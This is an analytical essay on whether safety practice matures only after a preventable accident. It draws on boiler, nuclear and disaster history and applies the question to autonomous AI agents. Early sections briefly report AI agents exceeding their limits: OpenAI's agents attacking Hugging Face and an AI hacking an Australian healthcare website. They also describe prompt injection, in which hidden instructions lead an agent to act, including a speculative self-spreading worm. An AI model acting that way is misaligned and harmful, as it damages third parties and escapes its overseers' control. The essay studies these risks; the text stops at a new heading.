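# Does safety practice mature only after a preventable accident? Past technologies and autonomous AI agents

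## The claim and how it can be tested

An AI agent is an artificial intelligence system that pursues a goal by taking actions with tools, such as running code or using websites, with little human direction. Unlike a chatbot, which answers questions in text, an agent may open a browser, write a program, run it, read the error message and try again. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of OpenAI's Operator, an early consumer agent that could book reservations and order groceries. Programmers use coding agents, which the software developer Simon Willison defines as systems where a language model writes code and tools then run or test it in a loop. The same abilities let an agent delete files or break into someone else's computer.

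Writers on AI safety often claim that every technology suffers a serious, preventable accident, and that sound engineering practice comes only afterwards. A common example is the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission found that NASA had ignored warnings from engineers. NASA grounded its shuttles for more than two years while it changed the hardware and the way it handled risk.

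### What proponents say

Willison (2026), in *LLM predictions for 2026, shared with Oxide and Friends*, predicted a "Challenger disaster" for coding agents within the year. He reasoned that he and many others give these agents almost unlimited control of their computers, and each day that nothing goes wrong makes the practice look safer than it is. His worst case was a worm that spreads by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text for an agent to read and obey. A month earlier, Willison (2025) had wondered whether anyone would care about prompt injection before it caused headline-grabbing economic harm.

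*Skynet Isn't Sci-Fi* (2026), from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center, makes a broader version of the claim. It divides past failures into those where institutions did not notice a danger and those where they noticed but did not act. Gene editing is an example of the second kind. Scientists broadly agreed that nobody should yet make heritable changes to human genes, but no binding rule backed the agreement. China made the practice a crime only after a researcher announced the birth of the first gene-edited babies in 2018. The commentary says AI governance still has time to break this pattern.

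Bommasani and colleagues, writing at the request of California's governor, describe similar histories. For example, Volvo introduced the three-point seat belt in 1959, but the US government did not require belts in new cars until 1968. But they favor early action, arguing that policymakers can act on prediction because nobody needs to watch a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm.

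The bleakest version of the claim is third-hand. In *AI Has Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, Gardels reports an interview with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who described a conversation with the head of an AI company. The executive expected no effective government intervention before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. He thought this was the best case, because the alternative was a later and perhaps irreversible catastrophe.

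*OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026), a commentary from the Foundation for American Innovation, a US think tank, argues that complex systems will inevitably have accidents and that society should welcome the ones it can understand, because they yield knowledge and mobilise people. It counts the attack by OpenAI's agents on the AI company Hugging Face, which became public in July 2026, as an accident of this kind.

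These statements combine two claims. The first is that an accident is necessary, so practice does not mature without one. If this is meant to hold for every technology, a single technology that matured without a serious accident refutes it. The second is that an accident is sufficient, or nearly so, because people act once they see the damage. *Warning shots risk in the age of epistemological collapse* relies on both when it says that "without a warning shot, humans tend not to act" and that a single event can supply the clarity to change course. Elmore (2025), who campaigns for a pause in AI development, rejects the second claim in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*. She writes that "regulation cannot be written in blood alone" and thinks that colleagues who hope small disasters will win the argument for them are indulging a fantasy.

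### Four parts that can come apart

Necessity and sufficiency are still too coarse, because "practice matured after the accident" packs several assertions into one. There are four:

- **Preventability:** people could have avoided the incident.
- **Response:** practice changed afterwards.
- **Causation:** the incident caused the change.
- **Effect:** harm then fell.

Each can be true while the next is false.

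Smoking shows that a preventable harm can get very little response for a decade, even when people know of the danger and have a remedy. Bommasani and colleagues recount that robust evidence linking smoking to lung cancer emerged in the 1950s, and that the first US rule, in 1966, required a one-line warning on the packet. Smoking is a slow harm, though, rather than a single accident.

A response can also follow an incident that did not cause it. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* counts regulatory events concerning AI, which rose from 0.15 to 1.00 a month after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. No major AI disaster prompted the rise. The paper's statistical tests could not determine whether public attention drove the new rules or merely grew alongside them. If an AI system had killed a dozen people in December 2022, historians would very likely credit that accident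 with rules that would have come anyway.

An accident can also cause a rule that fails. After the Titanic sank in 1912, new regulations required ships to carry more lifeboats. The extra weight made the excursion steamer Eastland even more top-heavy, and in 1915 it capsized, killing 844 people. The causal link from accident to rule is strong here, but the rule made that ship less safe. Rules probably fail more often by being ineffective than by causing harm. *The Old AI*, an essay on early electricity, grants that electrical accidents prompted some rules that might not otherwise have been adopted, but warns that a response to an AI accident could focus on one company or one kind of model and leave the general cause unaddressed. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review note, finds recurring design flaws in early attempts to regulate new technologies. It argues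 that such rules succeed only when they include technical expertise, central oversight and some way to adapt.

### Three definitions and the disputes about them

A *first serious incident* is the first event that killed people, caused large losses or breached an outside party's systems, and that someone has publicly attributed to the technology. Attribution depends on disclosure, and Fischer and Presta point out in *AI Goes Off Script* (2026) that companies now decide how, when and what to report after an AI system escapes its limits. Hugging Face went to the FBI without knowing who had attacked it, according to the Foundation for American Innovation, so the attribution came weeks after the event. It makes sense to date the event itself and note the delay.

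It is harder to agree on how severe an incident must be to count. In October 2026, Akhil Bhardwaj wrote in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe* that AI firms had already lost control of their models, and mentioned an AI that hacked a government healthcare website in Australia, but he placed large-scale, real-world harm in the future. Under the definition above, a break-in is enough, so the first serious incident with AI agents has already happened. A reader who requires deaths or a blackout will disagree. More facts may not settle the disagreement, according to the essayist Gwern, who is quoted in a comment under *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*. Gwern calls a warning shot "a conclusion, not a fact or observation", and says that what one person considers a warning shot, another considers an easily patched bug.

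The date also depends on how the technology is defined. For "AI" it is no later than 2018, when an Uber test car under computer control killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, but for agents that use software tools it would be years later. The categories of incident remain unsettled too. NIST's *AI Incident Response*, a set of slides from the US standards agency, proposes separating attacks on AI systems from harm that AI systems do through misuse or malfunction. If an outsider hijacked an agent and used it against a third party, the incident would seem to belong to both categories.

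An incident is *preventable* if those responsible had a warning and an affordable remedy beforehand. This is stricter than everyday usage and excludes true failures of detection, in which nobody had a warning. Proponents do not always agree which failures these are. The GW Regulatory Studies Center says that nobody had considered an event like the Morris worm of 1988 plausible, whereas Bommasani and colleagues cite published concern about computer security from 1976. CSET's *AI Accidents* observes that even the most extreme accidents can look predictable and preventable in retrospect, a tendency psychologists call hindsight bias. Accepting only warnings that were published before the event and named the mechanism partly corrects for this.

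Even then, a warning can be weak evidence. Willison said in January 2026 that he predicts a headline-grabbing prompt injection attack every six months, and that it hasn't happened yet. Someone who repeats a warning often enough will have given it before any accident, so a fair test also has to count the times when no accident followed.

Columbia Engineering's *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* lists some safeguards for AI agents: logging every change an agent makes, having it rehearse in simulation before it touches a real system, and putting checks at several levels. None of these is unusual, but a firm that makes its agents rehearse spends time that a competitor may not.

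Safety practice is *mature* when it is written down, enforced and independently checked, and a measured fall in harm has followed. Those who advise on AI agents acknowledge that agents do not yet have such practice. In guidance from May 2026, quoted in TinyFish's *Five Eyes to Enterprises*, two US agencies and their counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom told organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly until security practices and standards mature.

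The definition allows the enforcer to be a private body as well as a government. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, thinks that markets usually enforce safety standards before governments do. Insurers funded Lloyd's Register because they needed to know which ships were likely to sink, and fire insurers funded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to test electrical devices, decades before US workplace law addressed the subject. If an insurer refuses to cover a ship that fails inspection, the insurer's standard binds the owner about as firmly as a statute would.

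Its last clause, which requires a fall in harm, causes more trouble. *Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* reports that there is no agreed standard for adequate AI regulation, and that the main indexes count laws and strategies without measuring whether harm declines. Requiring a fall in harm corrects for that, but it also biases the test in favor of the claim. If a technology's makers kept it safe from the first day, it has no fall to show, so read literally, the clause would exclude a counterexample to the claim that an accident is necessary. Such a technology should count as mature if its rate of harm was low from the start and stayed low.

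### A record of five dates

A fair comparison needs the same entries for every technology: the first published warning, the first serious incident, the first new institution, the first binding rule and the first measured fall in harm. The *lag* is the time from the first serious incident to binding, enforced practice.

*Exploring Known Unknowns in the AI Regulatory Landscape* provides a precedent by recording the dates of a new capability, its first official recognition and the first binding rule. It counts from the invention, so its figure of 23 years from the first flight to federal aviation regulation does not measure the delay after an accident. The choice of end point matters just as much, since nuclear power was regulated within 4 years but did not get an independent safety regulator for 33. Two of the post's conventions are worth keeping. An interval can be negative, when a rule precedes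 the event it governs, and a case with no rule yet stays open, with the time elapsed so far as a minimum.

In an invented example, cities begin to lay electrically heated pavement to melt snow. In March 2001 an engineer warns in a trade journal that worn insulation will let current reach wet slabs, and recommends a cheap cut-off switch. In January 2004 a slab electrocutes two pedestrians. The cities found a testing laboratory in June 2005. In September 2008 a law requiring the switch takes effect and inspectors start work. The death rate falls for the first time in 2010.

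| Entry | Date | Distance from first serious incident |
|---|---|---|
| First published warning | March 2001 | 2 years 10 months before |
| First serious incident | January 2004 | 0 |
| First new institution | June 2005 | 1 year 5 months after |
| First binding rule | September 2008 | 4 years 8 months after |
| First measured fall in harm | December 2010 | 6 years 11 months after |

The lag is 4 years and 8 months. If inspections had begun a year after the law, the lag would be 5 years and 8 months, even though the date of the rule would be the same.

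The last row needs a rate. If heated pavement killed six people in 2004, when cities had 1,500 kilometres of it, and six again in 2010, when they had 6,000, the count would be the same, but deaths per 1,000 kilometres would have dropped from 4 to 1. If the rate had already reached 2 by the end of 2007, because manufacturers had switched to a cheaper slab that happened to run at a lower voltage, that part of the fall would have come before the rule, and inspectors could not take credit for it.

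The warning and the switch support the claim that the accident was preventable, the laboratory and the law show that there was a response, and the death rate bears on whether that response had an effect. The table has no row for causation, which dates cannot establish, though they can rule it out when the supposed effect came first.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Theory can explain why an accident might or might not change practice, and what evidence each mechanism would leave, but not how often either outcome occurs. Case histories provide the dates and most of what is known about whether accidents were preventable and how people responded. They are weaker evidence of causation, because nobody can observe how practice would have developed in the 1910s if the Titanic had not sunk. The sample is also skewed towards disasters, which leave inquiries and archives. *The history, epistemology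 and strategy of technological restraint* argues that technologies people chose not to deploy are hard to study, so scholars probably underestimate how often restraint occurs.

Statistical studies provide the best evidence on cause and effect because they can compare organisations that had an accident with similar ones that did not, but they need data on both the harm and the amount of use. Experiments can give two groups the same facts and tell only one group the outcome. This shows how much of the judgement that "they should have known" comes from knowing the outcome, though a volunteer reading a short description is in a very different position from a company with a release date.

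The record of AI agent incidents is the only direct evidence about agents. It shows when warnings, incidents and responses occurred, to the extent that companies disclose them. So far it provides little evidence of whether the responses reduced harm, because detecting a fall in harm per task requires several years of counts of both harms and tasks.

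## Theories of why accidents do or do not change practice

Sociologists and engineers have studied why organisations have accidents, and their theories mostly concern preventability and effect. Political scientists have studied why only some disasters change the law, which is a question about response and causation.

### Warnings that nobody puts together

The British sociologist Barry Turner thought that disasters take years to develop. In *The Organizational and Interorganizational Development of Disasters*, Turner (1976) examined the public inquiries into three disasters, and he eventually reviewed 84 British inquiry reports. One of the three was at Aberfan in Wales, where a heap of coal waste slid onto a village school in 1966 and killed 144 people. Local officials had complained in writing about the danger several years before.

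In his model, people begin with shared beliefs about what is dangerous and take precautions based on them. During an *incubation period*, events that contradict those beliefs accumulate unnoticed. Then something triggers the disaster, rescuers improvise, and an inquiry leads people to revise their beliefs and rules.

Ansell's *Disaster Incubation* lists Turner's reasons why nobody acts in time to prevent a disaster. The relevant information may be completely unknown. More often, people have it but do not appreciate its importance, do not combine it with what others know, do not pass bad news to senior managers, or have no category for it. An organisation has no warning at all only in the first case, so Turner's account implies that most disasters are preventable if a remedy was affordable. However, it is generous to call a warning "available" when the information is scattered across several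 offices.

Turner also expected accidents to change practice, because an inquiry turns a vague problem into a well-defined one that people can solve. But they then solve only that problem. After Aberfan, Parliament passed a law on the stability of waste tips, which did nothing about the habit of dismissing complaints from outsiders. Harm from accidents of the same kind should therefore fall much more than harm from other accidents. The American sociologist Charles Perrow saw this narrow focus as a barrier to learning. In a passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, a retrospective on Turner's work, Perrow added that investigators examine only the systems that failed and ignore similar ones that did not.

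Diane Vaughan, who studied the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, used the term *normalization of deviance* for the way people come to accept a warning they have seen. Engineers notice a part behaving outside its expected limits, analyse it and judge the risk acceptable. The flight succeeds, so they treat the new behaviour as normal and compare the next, larger deviation with it. This can happen without anyone breaking a rule. Ansell notes that compartmentalised information helps to keep the assumptions in place. Simon Willison describes the same mechanism when he worries that each uneventful day makes a risky practice with coding agents look safer.

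If Vaughan is right, an outsider with the same data might have prevented the accident, but insiders probably would not have. An accident shocks insiders into changing their practice. The improvement will last only if the pressures on them change too; otherwise they start normalizing deviations again from a new baseline. NASA's loss of a second shuttle, Columbia, in 2003 fits this prediction.

### Accidents that no management can rule out

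Perrow developed his theory after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. It depends on two properties of a system. *Interactive complexity* means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned and operators cannot quickly understand. *Tight coupling* means that a disturbance in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. In a system with both, several trivial failures can combine into a disaster. Perrow (1981), in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island*, called this a *normal accident*. He meant that it is bound to happen at some plant at some time, even among the best-run, not that it happens often.

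Perrow also explained why practice changes after such accidents without making anyone much safer. Owners like to describe an accident as "discrete", meaning that one part or one person failed, because they can then fix that fault and keep the system. Perrow thought the real danger came from failures combining. He expected about sixteen more serious accidents or near accidents at US nuclear plants over the next five years, roughly as many as the industry had already had.

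New safeguards can add to the danger because they are extra parts that can interact with the rest of the system. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow cites Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) describes a 1966 accident at the Fermi reactor in Michigan, where a piece of zirconium installed as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

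Dulac and colleagues nevertheless find Perrow too pessimistic because, in their view, he considers only one engineering remedy, redundancy (adding backups). Engineers can also replace a dangerous material with a harmless one, or loosen the coupling so that operators have time to think. They can also limit the damage from an accident without foreseeing every cause. Dulac and colleagues give the example of a ship, which can carry lifeboats whatever might sink it. Such measures can add risks of their own, however, as the weight of extra lifeboats contributed to the capsizing of the Eastland.

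Perrow's claim is also narrower than its reputation suggests. In another passage quoted in *Barry Turner*, he granted that most accidents in risky systems came from a major failure that people could have prevented, and that only "a substantial minority" came from interactions among small failures.

### How to tell whether Perrow or Turner is right

Turner and Perrow would both expect to find an old warning in the files, so finding one does not show which of them is right. Turner would say that people could have acted on it. Perrow replies that investigators keep searching after an accident until they find something that can pass for a warning.

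Three Mile Island shows how hard it is to choose between them. A valve stuck open, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. Operators at an Ohio plant had done the same about eighteen months earlier, and engineers at the reactor's manufacturer had urged the company to alert every plant with that equipment. Perrow recounts this and still calls the accident unpreventable. One of his reasons is that utilities sent the regulator about 2,000 event reports a year, and nobody could have known which to heed.

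A blind test could settle whether engineers can recognize warnings before an accident. Researchers would collect a year's reports from every plant, including the many that had no accident, and ask engineers who did not know the outcomes to rank the reports by urgency. Suppose there were 2,000 reports, and three described the mechanism of a later accident. If the engineers ranked those three in the top 50, the warnings were recognizable beforehand, as Turner thought. If the three were scattered around the middle of the list, Perrow would be right that they became warnings only in retrospect.

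The test would also have to cover remedies. If some plants adopted the recommended fix and others did not, Turner would expect fewer accidents at the plants that did, while Perrow would expect those plants to have about as many accidents as the others, but of different kinds.

The evidence from Three Mile Island is mixed on this second point. After the accident the manufacturer sent out the instructions its engineers had wanted, but within months those instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the industry moved back towards the old ones. But an indicator in the control room showed only whether the valve had been sent a signal to close, and one that showed whether it had closed would probably have helped, at modest cost. Hopkins (2001), in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, concludes that it was not, and that management failures readily explain it. He seems to be right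 at least about the warnings, because the engineers' memos had described the operators' mistake before the operators made it. If even Perrow's best-known example was preventable, unpreventable accidents must be rarer than he suggested.

### Organisations that cannot afford to learn by accident

Researchers at Berkeley asked why some organisations that do dangerous work hardly ever have a catastrophe. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987), in *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, studied flight operations on aircraft carriers. La Porte and Consolini, in *Working in Practice But Not in Theory*, also drew on research into US air traffic control and a Californian electricity grid that included a nuclear plant. They argued that such organisations cannot learn by trial and error, because a major failure would do more harm than any lesson could justify. Instead, their staff rehearse,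 run simulations and study near misses.

In *Organizing for High Reliability*, Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999) called the underlying habit "collective mindfulness". It includes a preoccupation with failure and a willingness to defer to expertise. On an aircraft carrier, for example, the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing.

High-reliability theory contradicts the claim that an accident is necessary, because it implies that practice can mature through imagination and small errors. Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that 776 US naval aircraft were destroyed in 1954 and seven in 2015. This decline is limited evidence for the theory, because the counts don't allow for changes in the number of flights and the navy had many accidents to learn from.

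Dulac and colleagues object that the Berkeley group chose systems that are not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers keep planes far apart to leave time to correct mistakes, and a carrier in peacetime can cancel flying in bad weather. On this view, the organisations' good safety records support Perrow, because they result from slack. Safety is also nearly their whole purpose, which is not true of a company that has to ship a product. If the objection holds, high-reliability methods may work without a prior disaster only where people are free to stop work.

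### Safety as control of a whole system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT and a co-author of that critique, treats safety as a problem of control. A *hazard* is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if outside conditions are bad enough. Accidents happen when the design, the operators, the managers and the regulators together fail to keep the system out of such states. A system can fail even when every part works as specified. For example, the Mars Polar Lander's legs produced a spurious signal when they unfolded. The software was written, as specified, to treat such a signal as a landing, so it shut down the engines too early.

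*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's approach to AI. A controller, whether a person or a machine, needs four things: a goal that includes safety limits, the ability to act on the system, the ability to observe it and an accurate model of how it behaves. Someone who supervises an AI agent but sees only its final report lacks the ability to observe it, even if the agent is reliable.

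In *Safety-III*, Leveson disputes the history behind the claim that safety practice matures only after accidents. She argues that engineers in nearly every industry have always put prevention first, and that hospitals control infection without waiting for a crisis. That may be true of hospitals now, but they developed their infection-control procedures after a great deal of infection. Leveson also accepts that designers learn from failure, and thinks most major accidents result from the overconfidence that success brings.

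Her theory predicts that people can prevent most accidents by analysing hazards in advance. If an accident happens, its effect on practice depends on the investigation. Investigators who stop at a single root cause, such as an operator's error, will leave the hazard in place. Harm should fall only if they find out why the whole set of controls allowed the accident.

### When a disaster changes the law

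The political scientist John Kingdon, in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), described three streams that usually develop separately: problems that demand attention, proposals that specialists have worked out, and the political mood. A *policy window* opens when the three come together, and an advocate can then get a prepared proposal adopted. A disaster supplies the problem, but the proposal usually has to exist already. So the accident may explain the timing of a law but not its contents. A historian can check this by looking for drafts that predate the accident.

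*Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting* (Birkland, 1998) compares natural disasters with industrial accidents. It treats both as *focusing events*, meaning sudden harms that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. Most of these events changed which issues dominated the agenda. They could also mobilise interest groups, some of which tried to widen the issue while others tried to contain it.

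Whether a disaster led to a law depended partly on who was ready to press for one. Birkland found that an organised community of scientists and engineers pressed for action on earthquakes, and that hurricanes had much less of one. The legislation he lists in *Lessons of Disaster* fits this explanation. Congress created an earthquake programme in 1977, partly in response to earthquakes in Alaska and California. It created a windstorm programme only in 2004, copying the earthquake programme.

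Even when a law passes, it may have little effect. Birkland describes decades of US legislation meant to reduce damage from future disasters, and concludes that officials' behaviour had not changed. From 1988 to mid-1996, the main grant programme for this purpose received less than 2% of what the government spent on general disaster relief, and communities could apply only after a disaster had struck. Politicians gain more from handing out immediate aid than from reducing future damage. Subsidised flood insurance added to the risk by encouraging people to build where floods were likely.

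A later programme, Project Impact, paid for preparations before disasters happened. Its supporters credited it with limiting the damage in Seattle from a 2001 earthquake, but one earthquake is weak evidence. The Bush administration ended the programme the same year.

### Too early to know, too late to change

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that change is slow and expensive. An incident is preventable only if people have both a warning and a practical remedy, and Collingridge's dilemma suggests that they may have both at once only briefly, or not at all.

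According to Perrow, the US Atomic Energy Commission decided in 1973 that existing nuclear reactors, and those it would license over the next four years, did not need a backup system for emergency shutdown. The commission knew of the risk and the remedy but considered refitting the plants too expensive.

Faster development could make the dilemma worse. Leveson (2011), in *Engineering a Safer World*, estimates that a basic discovery took about thirty years to become a commercial product in the early twentieth century and now takes two or three. That leaves less time to discover harms before a product is in wide use. But entrenchment is a matter of degree. A company can update software overnight, although customers who have built their work around it may object. A bad enough accident can also make people willing to pay for a remedy they had rejected as too expensive.

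The theories make these predictions about the four parts of the claim:

| Theory | Preventability | Response | Causation | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turner: incubation | Usually preventable | Inquiry leads to new rules | Strong | Harm falls mainly for similar accidents |
| Vaughan: normalized deviance | Preventable, but insiders have accepted the risk | Quick reform | Strong | Fades if the old pressures remain |
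| Perrow: normal accidents | Not preventable in complex, tightly coupled systems | Owners fix the part that failed | Strong | Small, and sometimes harmful |
| High-reliability theory | Preventable | Starts before any major accident | Weak | Harm stays low |
| Leveson: systems view | Preventable through hazard analysis | Depends on the investigation | Varies | Large only if the controls change as a whole |
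| Kingdon: policy windows | No prediction | Needs a ready proposal and political support | Explains timing more than content | No prediction |
| Birkland: focusing events | No prediction | Likelier with an organised group behind it | Partial | Often small |
| Collingridge: dilemma of control | Early on there is no warning, later no cheap remedy | Late and costly | Accident reveals the harm | Limited by entrenchment |

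## Case histories from boilers, aircraft, medicines and nuclear power

Steam boiler explosions killed Americans for almost a century before engineers published national rules for building boilers. The explosions were so frequent, over so long a period, that economists can check whether steamboat travel was already becoming safer before Congress passed a law, which is possible in few other case histories.

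### Steamboats: 36 years from the first deaths to an enforced law

James Watt built low-pressure steam engines. He opposed higher pressure, which would have made them more powerful and cheaper to run, because he expected boilers to burst. Soon after his patent expired in 1800, Oliver Evans in the United States and Richard Trevithick in England built high-pressure engines. Nancy Leveson tells this story in *High-Pressure Steam Engines and Computer Software*, a 1992 paper reprinted in IEEE PSES's *Product Safety Engineering Newsletter* (2021). Watt's warnings and some well-publicised accidents slowed the spread of the new engines in England. They had much less effect on American rivers, where fuel was plentiful and a crude, powerful engine suited the boat owners.

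The first deadly explosion on an American steamboat happened aboard the Washington, near Marietta, Ohio, in June 1816. According to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, Philadelphia's city council appointed a panel the next year. It recommended that every boat carry two safety valves, one locked so the crew could not tamper with it, and that boilers be tested much as gun barrels were. The state legislature ignored the panel. Also in 1817, a British parliamentary committee called for frequent boiler inspections, but nobody implemented them either.

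A full remedy may not have existed in 1817, because the Philadelphia panel could not say why boilers exploded. Engineers had already fitted safety valves, which let out steam at a set pressure, and lead plugs, which were supposed to melt if the boiler overheated. Leveson writes that these failed because engineers did not understand what happened inside a boiler, and because they assumed operators would be careful, when real crews could get more work out of an engine by overriding its safety devices. A locked valve would have helped with the overriding even before engineers understood boilers better.

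*Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) describes a sequence common to many steamboat boiler explosions. Boilers usually burst at or near a dock. The pump that supplied their water ran off the main drive shaft, so it stopped when the boat stopped. The crew kept the fire burning so that they could raise steam again quickly. The water level fell, the exposed metal overheated and weakened, and the boiler burst. Rivermen knew that low water was dangerous but not why. A separate pump, known as a "doctor", kept working while the boat stood still, but it came into wide use only in the years just before 1852.

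The explosion of the Helen McGregor at Memphis in 1830, which killed about 60 people, led the Treasury to pay the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for applied science, to investigate. Historians consider this the first federal research grant. The institute's team built experimental boilers and blew some up in a quarry. They disproved the popular theory that water inside a boiler broke down into hydrogen, which then exploded, and showed that a slow rise in pressure could burst a boiler as surely as a sudden one. But the institute printed only 500 separate copies of its report, and Langlois and colleagues find that people were still confused about the causes a decade later. The findings did not reach a wide audience until 1849, 19 years after the explosion, when the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in an edition of 10,000.

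Congress moved slowly too. Senator Thomas Hart Benton, who helped defeat one boiler bill, said he had travelled widely without an accident because he always asked whether the machinery was in good order. Congress later recorded that petitions had been arriving for years and that a House committee had drafted a bill in 1832. The Senate passed another in January 1838, but the House resisted until the Moselle blew up near Cincinnati in April. Langlois and colleagues put the deaths at 151, while Invention & Technology gives figures that imply more than 180.

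Congress then passed the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*, which required a boiler inspection every six months but did not specify what inspectors had to check. Federal judges appointed the inspectors, and the boat's owner paid them $5 a visit. The law also treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise. Few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

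The U.S. Congress's 1852 act required inspectors to test each high-pressure boiler once a year by pumping water into it at one and a half times its permitted working pressure. That working pressure could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. Inspectors could put one safety valve beyond the crew's reach. They also had to confirm that the boat could feed its boilers while standing still, which addressed the explosions at docks. The government now paid for the inspections, and inspectors licensed engineers and pilots. The pressure test and the valve provision were essentially what the Philadelphia panel had proposed 35 years earlier.

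Dates alone are poor evidence that explosions caused these laws. The Commissioner of Patents counted 233 steamboat explosions from 1816 to 1848, roughly one every seven weeks, with 2,562 deaths. Any law Congress passed in that period, for whatever reason, would have followed a recent disaster.

The explosion of the steamboat Moselle in 1838 seems to have prompted the House to act when it did, but the Senate had already passed its bill. By 1852, besides the deaths, Congress had fourteen years' experience with a weak law, a widely available explanation of why boilers burst, and better safety equipment that it could require. Western boat owners also supported a new law and wanted the government to pay for inspections. At their urging, Congress dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

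### Whether the steamboat laws worked

In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power* (1966), the historian John Burke described an unregulated system that failed and gave way to increasingly enlightened federal regulation. *Gently Down the Stream* (2002), a Harvard law student's paper, similarly credits the combined acts of 1838 and 1852 with a dramatic fall in explosions and deaths.

Langlois and colleagues tested Burke's account by dividing the number of explosions on western rivers by the distance that passengers and crew travelled. Their figures imply 4 explosions in 1825 and 16 in 1850, but people travelled about 32 times as far in 1850, so the risk per mile had fallen by almost 90%. Single years are erratic, so averages over several years are more reliable. The yearly rates average about 44 explosions per billion person-miles for 1825–1829, 8 for 1848–1852 and 2 for 1853–1860. Most of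 the improvement therefore came before the law that had any force.

Some of it came from what the historian Louis Hunter called "plodding progress" by mechanics who machined parts more precisely or made boilers easier to clean. The economists suggest that changes in ownership also helped. Between 1840 and 1860, the share of boats with five or more owners fell from 32% to 14%, and an owner with a larger stake in a boat has more reason to train and supervise the crew.

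The economists then used regression, a statistical method, to separate the effects of the laws from those of the long-term trend, the age of the fleet and crowding on board. The 1838 act had no detectable effect. After the 1852 act, explosions per mile were about 65% lower than the other factors would predict. When the economists repeated the analysis as if the law had arrived in 1848 or 1850, the effect was no longer statistically significant, so something does seem to have changed around 1852.

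The law may not have been the only cause of the improvement. Doctor pumps, glass water gauges and stronger boiler ends were spreading at about the same time, and the law sped up the adoption of steam gauges. A return to normal after an unusually bad spell is a less likely explanation, because there were fewer explosions per mile in 1851 and 1852 than in 1848 or 1850.

The economists also projected what the rate would have been if the earlier trends had continued. The actual rate was 77% below the projection in 1853 but only 42% below it in 1860. The narrowing gap may mean that the law brought forward safety improvements that steamboats would have reached later anyway. Even so, it saved people who would have died in the meantime. Burke seems to have been right about the second law but wrong about the system it replaced.

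### Factory boilers and the Brockton explosion

The 1852 act covered only steamboats that carried passengers. A letter to *Scientific American* credited it with making explosions rare and recommended a similar law to prevent other boiler disasters. In February 1850, two years before the act, a factory boiler exploded on Hague Street in Manhattan and brought down a hat manufacturer's building. The explosion killed more than 60 people, many of them young boys, according to *George Herman Babcock*, an American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) profile of the boiler designer. No national code for factory boilers appeared until 65 years after the explosion.

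Private standards came first. Brennan, in *One Code, One Inspector, One Stamp, One Hundred Years*, dates the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company to 1866. Hartford developed construction standards in 1888, and the boiler manufacturers' association adopted them the next year. But a factory owner who did not buy insurance could ignore an insurer's standards, and in 1897 Hartford counted 365 boiler explosions across the country.

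On 20 March 1905 a boiler explosion destroyed the R. B. Grover shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts. The National Board, an association of boiler inspectors, counts 58 people killed and 150 injured. The factory had kept a boiler from 1890 alongside its newer ones. Its chief engineer, David Rockwell, distrusted the old boiler but connected it that cold morning for extra heat. The plant manager telephoned about a strange humming in the radiators, and Rockwell's assistant told him that all was well. The boiler exploded less than five minutes later. The wooden building collapsed, and broken gas lines fed the fire.

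This accident was preventable, because the person in charge had doubts about that boiler and the factory could have left it switched off.

Massachusetts created a Board of Boiler Rules about two years later. In 1911 ASME set up a committee to write a code that every state could adopt. Its chairman had served on the Massachusetts board. ASME published the 1914 edition in 1915. The code specified how to build a stationary boiler and what pressure it could carry, but it was binding only in states that adopted it. In 1919 state inspectors founded the National Board to promote uniform enforcement.

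The Brockton explosion led Massachusetts to put safety standards into law, but manufacturers had already been working towards uniform rules for years. Edward Meier, who proposed the ASME code in 1911, ran a boiler company. His *Revision of Boiler Laws of United States Steamboat Inspection Service* reported in 1903 that his trade association was pressing federal inspectors to rewrite their rules for steamboat boilers. Manufacturers also had a commercial motive for wanting uniform rules. One industry official described a boiler that carried 22 stamps to satisfy different authorities.

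Britain offers a rough comparison. Leveson reports that it enforced high standards in the late nineteenth century, and that boiler explosions killed 14 people there in 1905, against 383 in the United States. The Brockton explosion caused only about 15% of the American deaths, so it does not explain the gap. But the United States may have had many more boilers, and death rates can't be calculated without knowing how many were in use in each country.

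South Carolina was the last state to pass a boiler law, in 2005, after 30 years and 19 failed bills. Supporters finally met with the businesses that had opposed the earlier bills and agreed to leave out pressure vessels other than boilers. After the Senate passed the new bill, a boiler explosion in Columbia killed an operator named Tommy Jarvis. His family lobbied legislators and called the governor's office the night before the veto deadline. The National Board credits the family with speeding up the process. The accident may have saved the bill, but supporters had already made the compromise that allowed it to pass.

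### Air traffic control after the Grand Canyon collision

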